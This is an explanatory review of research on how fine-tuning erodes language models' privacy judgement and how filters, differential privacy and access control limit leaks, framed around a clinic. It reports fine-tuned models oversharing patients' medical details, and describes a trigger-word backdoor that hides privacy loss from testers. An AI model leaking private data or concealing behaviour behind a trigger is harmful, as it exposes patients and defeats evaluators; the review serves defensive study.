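Goel and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen CIMemories scenarios and a simpler score, the share of responses that reveal nothing inappropriate. This score ignores completeness and can't be compared with GPT-5's 25.1%. The small model GPT-5 nano both labelled the facts and judged the responses. The public version of CIMemories lacks many of the original labels, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), which may be why Goel and colleagues needed new ones. Two people who checked 30 responses agreed with each other on 93.3% of them, but the paper says only that the automated judge agreed with people in most cases.

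### One assistant trained in two ways

The main experiment compares two versions of the same training data. GPT-4o mini generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, for tasks like scheduling and finding documents, and wrote two responses to each. In the "helpful" version, the assistant uses any information it can access, without asking first, while in the control version it does the task but asks before using emails, files or other sources.

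For example, a user asks for a reminder about their last appointment. Both responses give the doctor's name, the date and the time. The control response then offers further help with the appointment, while the helpful one mentions the user's back pain and says the assistant has found articles about it.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned six models on each version, using three runs with different random seeds. These are the shares of PrivacyLens questions that the models answered correctly:

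| Model | Original | After helpful data | After control data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

The headline results are relative changes, which divide the change in accuracy by the original accuracy:

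$$\Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{ft}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{base}}}.$$

GPT-4o mini dropped 82.6 percentage points from 84.2%, a relative drop of 98.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped 24.9 points from 64.5%, a relative drop of 38.6%. The average relative drop was 70.2% according to the text, but about 72% based on the figures in the table. On CIMemories, the average relative drop was only about 15%.

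The paper's text gives the drop in accuracy after control training as under 1.5%, but in its table three of the six models fell by 14% to 17% in relative terms. Even fine-tuning on cautious responses therefore seems to cause some loss of accuracy. The helpful data still reduced every model's accuracy far more, and since the requests were identical, the difference must come from the responses.

### Was the assistant data harmless?

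Goel and colleagues describe the helpful data as free of explicit privacy violations, because a personal assistant may properly use its user's information. That seems fair in the appointment example, since the user already knows about the back pain and nobody else hears of it.

But the instructions they gave GPT-4o mini suggest that the data wasn't harmless. They label the helpful response "degraded", ask for one that "crosses boundaries", and tell the model to present the intrusion as personalisation or efficiency and to note which privacy norm each response violates. So this experiment mostly shows that a model trained to ignore one kind of boundary, between its owner's apps and files, also approves disclosures to outsiders. That is useful to know, but less surprising than a collapse caused by harmless data.

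### Ordinary conversations, code and arithmetic

The better evidence about harmless data comes from datasets that other researchers had built for other purposes. Goel and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 examples from each, in a single pass. This table gives the relative change in PrivacyLens accuracy:

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations (EmpatheticDialogues) | −24.3% | −20.4% |
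| Customer support on Twitter (TweetSumm) | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code with added debugging output | −20.2% | −18.8% |

If GPT-4.1 mini started from the 95.5% in the earlier table, a relative drop of 20.4% would leave it at about 76%. It would then approve about 24% of the improper disclosures, up from 4.5%, even though nothing in a sympathetic chat about a crowded train teaches a model to reveal a bank customer's balance.

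Fine-tuning on school maths problems changed results by only 1.7%, so the drops are unlikely to be an effect of fine-tuning in general. The comparison is most convincing for GPT-4o mini, which also lost only 1.9% after training on the cautious assistant data. GPT-4.1 mini lost 14.2% after the same cautious training, so its drops of around 19% stand out much less.

Adding personal details to the training data increased GPT-4o mini's relative drop from 24.3% to 33.3%. Goel and colleagues put an invented profile before each emotional conversation, such as that of a 67-year-old nurse in Milwaukee with a paid-off mortgage. In the example they print, the conversation is about a failed diet and never uses the profile. They suggest that repeated exposure to such details weakens what a model has learned about when to mention them.

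The debugging result is the oddest, because its training data involves no people. A language model rewrote solutions to programming exercises so that they printed or logged their internal variables at every step. Goel and colleagues think the models learned a general tendency to show whatever information is available and applied it to private facts, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

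### Why ordinary safety tests miss it

Goel and colleagues also tested the models trained on emotional conversations and customer support on AgentHarm, which measures how a model handles openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. The AgentHarm scores moved by at most 2%, and the CommonsenseQA scores held steady or improved, while PrivacyLens accuracy fell by about a fifth. A company that checked only safety and ability would have missed the decline in privacy.

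This satisfies the second condition in the definition, but only for these moderate drops. The comparison didn't include the office-assistant models, which had much larger losses.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost many of its refusals after training on ordinary instructions. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh compare small customer-support models trained with and without personal data, and conclude that the personal data both weakens safety and increases leakage. Their result agrees with what Goel and colleagues found about personal details in training data, but it suggests that the damage doesn't always go unnoticed.

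### What a yes-or-no answer measures

In the PrivacyLens question that Goel and colleagues used, the model must judge whether it is acceptable to include the information in the message. It must answer with only "(A) Yes" or "(B) No". Every scenario describes an improper disclosure, so the right answer is always (B).

Random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 1.6%, answering "No" in only about 8 of the 493 scenarios, so it approved sharing in nearly all of them rather than guessing. However, a model that had merely learned to agree, or to choose (A), would get the same score. Including some scenarios in which sharing was proper would have helped to distinguish a loss of judgement from such a habit.

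Even without fine-tuning, answers to this question don't predict behaviour well. Shao and colleagues measured both, with and without an instruction to protect privacy:

| Model | Correct answers | Messages that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with privacy instruction | 91.3% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% |
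| Llama 3 8B, with privacy instruction | 71.8% | 20.5% |

Claude 3 Sonnet gave almost perfect answers but leaked more than the other models. The instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 40 points but lowered its leak rate by less than one point. Accuracy might also fall by 40 points with little change in what the model writes. Llama's leak rate was low partly because its messages were less helpful, such as one telling the recipient to look at the user's notes page.

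The CIMemories results therefore better indicate what a clinic would see, because they come from messages the models wrote. In one example, a user named Sharon wants a message asking her team lead for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 cites changes in her schedule. The version trained on helpful data mentions her reduced hours, her performance in a wound-care course and "the licensing situation", which hints at her suspended nursing licence.

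For GPT-4.1, 74.2% of the leaks were stored details the task didn't need, most often a home address. The other 25.8% gave too much medical or legal information to someone who had a right to some of it. None were classed as going to the wrong kind of recipient, so the behaviour on this test is oversharing with legitimate contacts. The average drop of 15% is a much smaller effect than the PrivacyLens figures suggest.

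### Inside the model

Goel and colleagues looked for the cause in Llama 3 8B, the only one of the six models whose weights are public. They converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as though the model had to answer at that point, and subtracted the probability of the leaky option from that of the safe one. Across 50 scenarios, the difference in the original model stayed near zero through the early layers and favoured the safe option near the end. In the fine-tuned model, it stayed near zero through most of the layers and ended up favouring the leaky option.

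They then computed a privacy direction for each layer by subtracting the average activation for leaky responses from the average for safe ones, much as Zhang and colleagues did for harm. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' directions is 1 if they match, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity dropped sharply from layer 25 onwards and reached −0.75 in the last layer. Fine-tuning hardly changed a direction for everyday knowledge calculated in the same way.

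Goel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning selectively overwrote the model's representation of privacy norms. The reversal in the last layer is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because that layer directly affects the choice of the next token. The reversal may reflect little more than the model's new tendency to give the answer that leaks private information. The drift in earlier layers is more informative, though it comes from one small model and 50 scenarios.

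A single direction may also be too crude to describe privacy. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports adding a privacy direction, learned from one set of norms, to a model's activations during a different test. This raised Llama 3.1's leak rate from 24.1% to 47.4%. Using a separate direction for each feature of contextual integrity reduced leakage in most models.

In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models to give the helpful kind of response only when the request began with a trigger word. Privacy scores were 8% to 14% lower with the trigger than without it. An attacker who could tamper with training data might use such a trigger to hide the privacy loss from a tester who doesn't know the word. But judging by the chart, the models scored no more than about 60% without the trigger, so the training seems to have weakened privacy there too.

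### Two partial repairs

The privacy direction can also identify risky training examples. Goel and colleagues scored each example by the dot product of its activation and the privacy direction in layer 27. A strongly negative score marks an example that moves the model away from protecting privacy. A chat in which someone describes feeling claustrophobic on a train scored −4.4, while a support conversation about missing icons on a watch scored −0.7. Long, emotional accounts of the user's life tended to score worst, and detached, businesslike exchanges scored best.

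Removing the worst 10% reduced GPT-4o mini's relative drop from 24.3% to 14.9%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 20.4% to 11.1%. Since OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of those models, the scores presumably came from Llama. If so, organisations that fine-tune a closed model through an online service could run the filter on a small open one. For the clinic, though, the filter would tend to remove the messages in which frightened patients say most about themselves, and those may be the messages for which the clinic most wants good drafts.

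Mixing cautious responses into the helpful data also reduced the damage, but only gradually. GPT-4o mini's relative drop was 98.1% with helpful data alone, 92.6% with one-tenth cautious data, 82.0% with a quarter and 65.0% with half. Even with half, it would have answered only about 29% of the questions correctly.

Goel and colleagues put 32 to 256 demonstrations of highly proactive help in the prompt before the test questions, without changing any weights, and found no statistically significant loss on either benchmark. The damage therefore seems to require training.

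### A second route to the same failure

The closest independent support comes from Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 examples where sharing data is the right advice, such as publishing research data so others can check it. They then asked the models for advice in situations where sharing needs permission or is wrong, such as what to do with a mobile app's user data. The rate of seriously bad answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

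This study avoids two of the weaknesses in Goel and colleagues' main experiment. The models wrote full answers instead of choosing between two options, and a language model checked the training examples and removed the few it considered improper. Scores on three broader alignment tests hardly changed, so this damage was also easy to miss. However, the study only tested how the models advised other people about data. It didn't test whether they would reveal the contents of a private file they had been given.

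The researchers also designed the test questions to resemble the training examples. When they reworded the questions, the rate of bad answers fell but stayed well above that of the original models. Bakman and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that requests with similar structure have similar internal representations, so training that changes a model's response to one also changes its response to the others. When they artificially reduced the similarity during training, the rate of bad answers fell in most settings.

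They suggest that privacy collapse may be a special case of this, in which the model fails to separate settings where sharing more is welcome from those where it isn't. That would fit the largest drops in Goel and colleagues' results, since requests to an office assistant look much like the PrivacyLens scenarios. It fits the results for debugging code poorly. Programming exercises have little in common with a message to a bank manager's son, but training on them still reduced the models' accuracy by about a fifth, so there may be more than one cause.

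Bakman and colleagues found that adding up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the size of the training set, didn't reliably help. Adding 50 examples of good answers to the same kind of privacy question brought the rate of bad answers back to that of the original models. Putting good examples in the prompt also removed nearly all of the effect. But to choose these examples, a developer has to know in advance which situations will go wrong.

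### Other training methods and newer models

Goel and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can cause a similar problem. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied research assistants that combine a company's private documents with web searches. An observer who sees only the searches may be able to piece together what the documents contain. Training the assistant only for task success made this leakage worse.

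When the reward also included a penalty for leaks, a small Qwen3 model's leak rate fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while its accuracy on the research questions rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) likewise reports that training on about 700 artificial examples, with rewards based on contextual integrity, substantially reduced improper disclosure on PrivacyLens. Whether training increases or reduces leaks therefore depends on what it rewards, since a reward only for finishing the task gives a model no incentive to withhold information.

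The models in the original study are also old; the newest, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. More recent models vary widely in how well they protect private information before any such fine-tuning. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), assistants built on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 completed most tasks with relatively few leaks, while those built on recent Gemini models, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 often leaked much more. Running the same tasks five times raised the share with at least one leak by about 4 to 19 percentage points.

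A high privacy score before fine-tuning may not protect a model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o began with some of the highest PrivacyLens scores, but their scores fell far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Greater ability may not help either. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extended CIMemories to 4,410 conversations between two AI agents and found that the more capable models leaked more. Leakage also grew up to threefold as conversations went from one turn to six, which suggests that single-message tests, like those in the original study, understate the risk in longer exchanges.

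Tests of privacy collapse have so far been mainly in English, and PrivacyLens reflects US norms. Hospitals outside the US might disagree with some of the answers scored as correct, particularly on what relatives may be told.

### The clinic's training data

The clinic's messages combine several of the risk factors. Patients describe their fears, nurses reply with sympathy, and good replies often include a detail from the patient's file that the patient didn't ask for. This is proper because the patient is entitled to the information. But thousands of such exchanges give a model many examples of correctly using the available information and few of leaving some out.

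Adding the missing cases should help. Staff could write examples in which the system has retrieved Ruth Adeyemi's file by mistake and the reply to the man about his blood test says only that March is fine. Bakman and colleagues' result suggests that even 50 such examples might make a large difference, though their result was for advice rather than drafting letters.

The clinic could also avoid the damage from fine-tuning by putting a few dozen good replies in the prompt to show the model the house style. Those replies would need to be invented or thoroughly anonymised. Otherwise the model would have other patients' details in its context for every draft, and could include any of them in a letter.

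## Whether combined layers and other defences close the gaps

Neither the filter nor the refusals have to be perfect if a leak must get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours this approach, called defence in depth, for AI safety in general because no single technique is reliable enough. Five safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent.

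Most of the evidence against filters and refusals comes from testing them separately, so the two might still work well together if they miss different leaks. They often do with phone numbers, but probably not with reworded facts.

### What two imperfect layers add up to

Suppose the clinic's assistant would produce 100 leaks if it had no protection. The filter alone would miss 30, and the model's refusals (including cases where it answers but leaves the personal data out) would miss 20. If the misses are independent, 6 leaks get through (0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06). If the filter also misses everything that the refusals miss, 20 get through, the same number as with refusals alone.

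Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a formula that covers the cases in between:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. For the clinic's figures, the square root is about 0.183:

| Correlation between misses | Leaks that get through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.8% |
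| 0.3 | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% |
| 0.76 (the highest possible here) | 20.0% |

Misses can be correlated because some leaks are harder to catch than others. Suppose the filter catches 70 of the 100 leaks, all values in a known format, and misses the other 30, all reworded facts. If refusals miss a fifth of each kind, 6 reworded facts get through both layers. If refusals instead miss 8 of the formatted values and 12 of the reworded facts, their overall miss rate is still 20%, but 12 leaks get through.

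Extra layers don't help with leaks that every layer misses. If a tenth of all leaks were worded so that no layer caught them, the clinic would still miss at least 10% of leaks, however many layers it added.

### Do filters and refusals miss the same leaks?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication argument on a related problem, stopping AI agents from taking dangerous actions such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. A set of 174 regular expressions missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying the two rates. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% did much worse as a pair, missing 5.2% when independent misses would have given 1.1%.

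This is encouraging for a pattern filter paired with refusals, since the two work in different ways. It is less encouraging for a language-model redactor like the one in CTIGuardian, which may fail on the same cases as the model whose answers it checks. But only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang doesn't claim to have shown that the two fail independently. Also, nobody in the test was trying to evade the safeguards.

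The rules also did much worse outside the area they were written for, missing 52.9% of one set of actions that mostly involved cloud computing. A pattern filter has the same problem with the remark about Adeyemi's antiretrovirals.

Earlier results suggest that filters and refusals miss some of the same disclosures. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, the models often withheld the name but still described the person in detail, and a filter for names would miss those descriptions too. Huang and colleagues' assistants were given a privacy instruction but still revealed clues such as a request for a low-sugar breakfast. Those clues are also the hardest for a filter to catch.

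With formatted values, one layer can make up for the other. GPT-5.2 read out most of the phone numbers in Wang and colleagues' pictures, but a pattern filter would probably have caught many of them. The layers were tested separately, so the amount of overlap is an inference. If a fact is reworded so that the filter can't recognise it, though, it gets through whenever the model fails to withhold it.

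Fine-tuning also changes the model after the clinic has tested the combination. If refusals miss 50% of leaks instead of 20%, and the filter's misses are independent of theirs, the share that gets through both rises from 6% to 15%. In the worst case, it rises to 30%. The model may also have memorised more personal data. If that doubles attempted leaks from 100 to 200, 30 get through instead of 6, again assuming independent misses, even though the filter works as before.

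### Removing personal data before training

The clinic could run a detector over its old messages and mask the personal data it finds before fine-tuning. Unlike an output filter, this protects against rewording. If every mention of Adeyemi's name is gone from the training data, fine-tuning can't teach the model her name in any spelling or language.

However, whatever the detector misses stays in the data. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites recall on clinical text of 97% for names but only 80% for care unit numbers. If the clinic's messages contained 10,000 of each, 300 names and 2,000 unit numbers would remain. Lukas and colleagues add that no publicly available detector marks more complex details, such as a description of someone's appearance.

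A detector that missed a name in the training data, perhaps because of an unusual spelling, is likely to miss it again when the model writes it. The clinic would do better to use different detectors for the training data and the output.

Masking also makes the model less useful. In Lukas and colleagues' tests, it reduced the model's ability to predict new text about as much as differential privacy did.

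### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training method $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

Suppose the clinic trains one model with a particular message from Adeyemi and another without it. Under the definition, any outcome, such as a model that reproduces her phone number, can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely in the first case as in the second, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 7.4 when it is 2, and 2,981 when it is 8. The allowance $\delta$ is usually well below one divided by the number of records.

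Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much any one example can adjust the model at each training step, then adding random noise to the combined adjustments. A value that appears in only one message therefore has too little influence to stand out from the noise.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further properties of the guarantee. Privacy losses accumulate, so by the simplest rule, two training runs on the same messages with $\varepsilon = 4$ each give a total of 8. Nothing done to the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again, so later fine-tuning on other data can erode a model's refusals but not this protection.

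Lukas and colleagues provided an early test. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European human rights cases, emails from Enron and reviews of healthcare providers, then had each model generate about four million tokens. This table gives the share of the identifiers in the training data that turned up in the output, across three model sizes:

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 8$) |
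|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 9–23% | about 3% |
| Enron emails | 6–7% | about 2% |
| Healthcare reviews | 11–14% | 5–7% |

An attacker would have had trouble using the remaining 3% from the court cases, because only about 3% of the identifiers the private models produced were real ones from the training data. A better-informed attacker, given a court case with a name removed and a list of 100 candidates, picked the right name 70% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 8% of the time after private fine-tuning, compared with 1% for random guessing.

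Some of the remaining risk arises because the guarantee protects each record, but facts about one person can appear in many records. If 40 messages mention Adeyemi's HIV, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each message weakens to $\varepsilon = 4$ for all 40 together, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 55. Lukas and colleagues describe this as protecting the people who contributed the data rather than the people it is about. The clinic could treat all the messages about one patient as a single record, but it would first have to find every message that mentions her, including those from her relatives.

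### Private training in 2025 and 2026

Google has since trained a one-billion-parameter language model this way from the start, with $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (*VaultGemma*, 2025). Google's researchers gave the model the openings of about a million training passages and found no sign that it had memorised any of them. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorised some text.

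The guarantee is weaker for repeated text, because each copy counts as a separate sequence and some documents may have appeared up to seven times. The model is also only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. If a clinic instead applied differential privacy only when fine-tuning an ordinary model, everything the model had memorised in pre-training would remain unprotected.

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well private fine-tuning works in practice. Its main attack tries to tell whether a given record was in the fine-tuning data. This matters to an HIV clinic because the mere fact that someone sent it a message can reveal a diagnosis. The score is the chance that the attack rates a record from the fine-tuning data above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5.

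With $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack scored 0.78 on average when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data and 0.73 when it didn't. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the scores were 0.64 and 0.61. Marek and colleagues therefore recommend keeping $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. But a per-record guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ should limit the score to about 0.55, so part of the 0.64 probably reflects something else, such as related records or the extra model the attacker trains for comparison. A simpler attack without that extra model scored at most 0.55 on average, even with $\varepsilon = 8$.

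Strict settings also make it harder for the model to learn facts. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and measured what share of its claims on AI topics were correct. The share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 31.6% after private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 8$. On science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for the similar-sized Gemma 3.

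Ramesh and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-2 invented facts. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in the training data. The noise that hides a patient number can evidently also hide a rare but important medical fact. But private fine-tuning did little harm to what a model had already learned, so the clinic might use it to teach a writing style and supply the medical facts through retrieval.

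Private training has done well in other comparisons. It prevented every extraction that Noor and colleagues attempted, and Szep and colleagues found it the most stable of their methods, though none of those methods removed leakage entirely. But it protects only what goes into the weights. If the system retrieves Adeyemi's file by mistake, the model can copy from the file no matter how privately the clinic trained the model.

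### Keeping data from people who may not see it

Access control can prevent that mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model whose detection rates are assumed rather than measured. In the model, refusals, an input classifier and an output filter together stop none of the requests that retrieve documents the user isn't allowed to see, because nothing in the text reveals the problem. Checking permissions for each document lets only 2% of these requests through. The same reasoning applies to the clinic, where an ordinary sentence from the wrong file looks the same as one from the right file.

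Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), a team at Microsoft, propose a strict version in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. Their rule is that the system may use a document only if everyone involved in the exchange may see it. If $P$ is the set of people involved and $A(u)$ is the set of documents that person $u$ may see, then

$$\text{usable documents} = \bigcap_{u \in P} A(u).$$

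When the man writes about his blood test, the people involved are the man and the nurse who will check the draft. The nurse may see both his file and Adeyemi's, but the man may see only his own. An ordinary system would check only the nurse's permissions and could retrieve either file. The stricter rule checks both people's permissions, so the system can retrieve only the man's file. Adeyemi's details never reach the model, so a filter doesn't need to catch them.

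The same rule applies to fine-tuning. Bhatt and colleagues would let people use a fine-tuned model only if they may see every document in its training data:

| Documents used for fine-tuning | Who may use the model |
|---|---|
| Public leaflets | Everyone |
| Leaflets and the man's file | The man and the nurse |
| Leaflets and Adeyemi's file | Adeyemi and the nurse |
| Leaflets and both files | The nurse |

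As the clinic includes more private documents, fewer people can use the fine-tuned model. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a service for fine-tuning models on company data, balances the number of documents against the number of users. It identifies groups of people who already share access to many documents, then favours a combination that covers many of both.

Fine-tuning a model only on records that everyone who sees its output is allowed to read works better in a company than in a clinic. A legal department may have thousands of contracts that all its lawyers can read, but a clinic has almost no private records that all its patients can read. A model trained on every patient's messages could help a nurse with her own notes, but the clinic couldn't use it to draft replies to patients. For those, it would have to use a general model or fine-tune one on leaflets and invented replies.

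Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters, masking and differential privacy only lower the chance of a leak, and that a filter can't tell whether an answer came from a document the reader isn't allowed to see. Their rule gives a firm guarantee about the documents it covers, whatever the model does with them. The rule may still seem excessive if the chance of a leak is small, and the clinic has to decide whether the guarantee is worth giving up most of its training data.

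The rule has other limits:

- **Wrong or outdated permissions.** The guarantee fails if someone lists the wrong person on a file. Permissions also change, and a model can't easily unlearn a document when someone loses access to it. Bhatt and colleagues leave both problems to future work.
- **Facts within a permitted document.** The man's own file might contain something his wife told the doctor in confidence. If he may open the file, the rule lets the assistant repeat it to him.
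- **Proper disclosures that it blocks.** A specialist at another hospital may need Adeyemi's medication list without having access to the clinic's records. Bhatt and colleagues allow the user to approve such exceptions, but a hurried nurse may approve a mistake as well.
- **Knowledge from elsewhere.** The rule doesn't cover what the original model memorised from the web or can infer from permitted facts.

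How the clinic enforces the rule also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three methods. The system can label each passage with its permissions and check them during the search, but every policy change means updating many labels. It can keep separate collections, which isolates the data best but duplicates shared documents. Or it can search everything and discard forbidden passages afterwards, which is easiest to build, but a single faulty check could let a forbidden passage reach the model.

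### Testing after each fine-tuning run

The clinic has to test the fine-tuned model whatever combination of defences it chooses, because results for the original model may no longer hold. Li and colleagues argue that developers should evaluate privacy throughout fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues suggest auditing the pre-training data, the fine-tuning data, the two together, and the pre-training data again after fine-tuning.

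Those audits cover memorisation. The clinic also needs to know what the assistant does with the files it receives, and what gets past the whole system:

| What to measure | A test the clinic could run |
|---|---|
| Memorised data | Add invented patient numbers to the training messages, then try to extract them |
| Refusals | Ask for a patient's address, with and without a hostile reason |
| Withholding | Supply the wrong patient's file alongside the right one and check the draft |
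| Proper sharing | Request a letter to a patient's doctor that has to name her medicine |
| Leaks past every layer | Run the same drafts through the filter and count what remains |

The invented numbers give a precise measure of memorisation, called exposure. The tester ranks all the possible numbers by how likely the model finds them, then calculates

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{possible numbers}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted number}).$$

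With 1,024 possibilities, a planted number ranked first has an exposure of 10, and one ranked 512th has an exposure of 1. If the model had learned nothing, the average would be about 1.44, and Marek and colleagues measured roughly that with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The tests include proper sharing because a model that withheld everything would pass all the others. The clinic should also count the leaks that get past every layer separately for each type of data and each language. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which can defeat both the input and output classifiers at once.

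The combined test can also show whether another layer is worth adding. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three language-model judges had missed. Testing the rules alone would have suggested that they improved the whole system.

A general safety score is a poor substitute for these tests, because it can change little even when privacy protection gets much worse. Of the 330 harmful requests in Qi and colleagues' 2023 test, 30 were about violating privacy. If a model refused all 30 before fine-tuning and complied with 15 afterwards, with no other changes, its overall failure rate would rise by only 4.5 percentage points. The safety test for GPT-5.6 has no category for personal data, so its score might not change in such a case.

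A general safety score can also miss privacy collapse. Even a score for privacy refusals wouldn't be enough, because the assistant should answer the man's question about his blood test. The clinic has to read the assistant's reply to find out whether it mentions Ruth Adeyemi.
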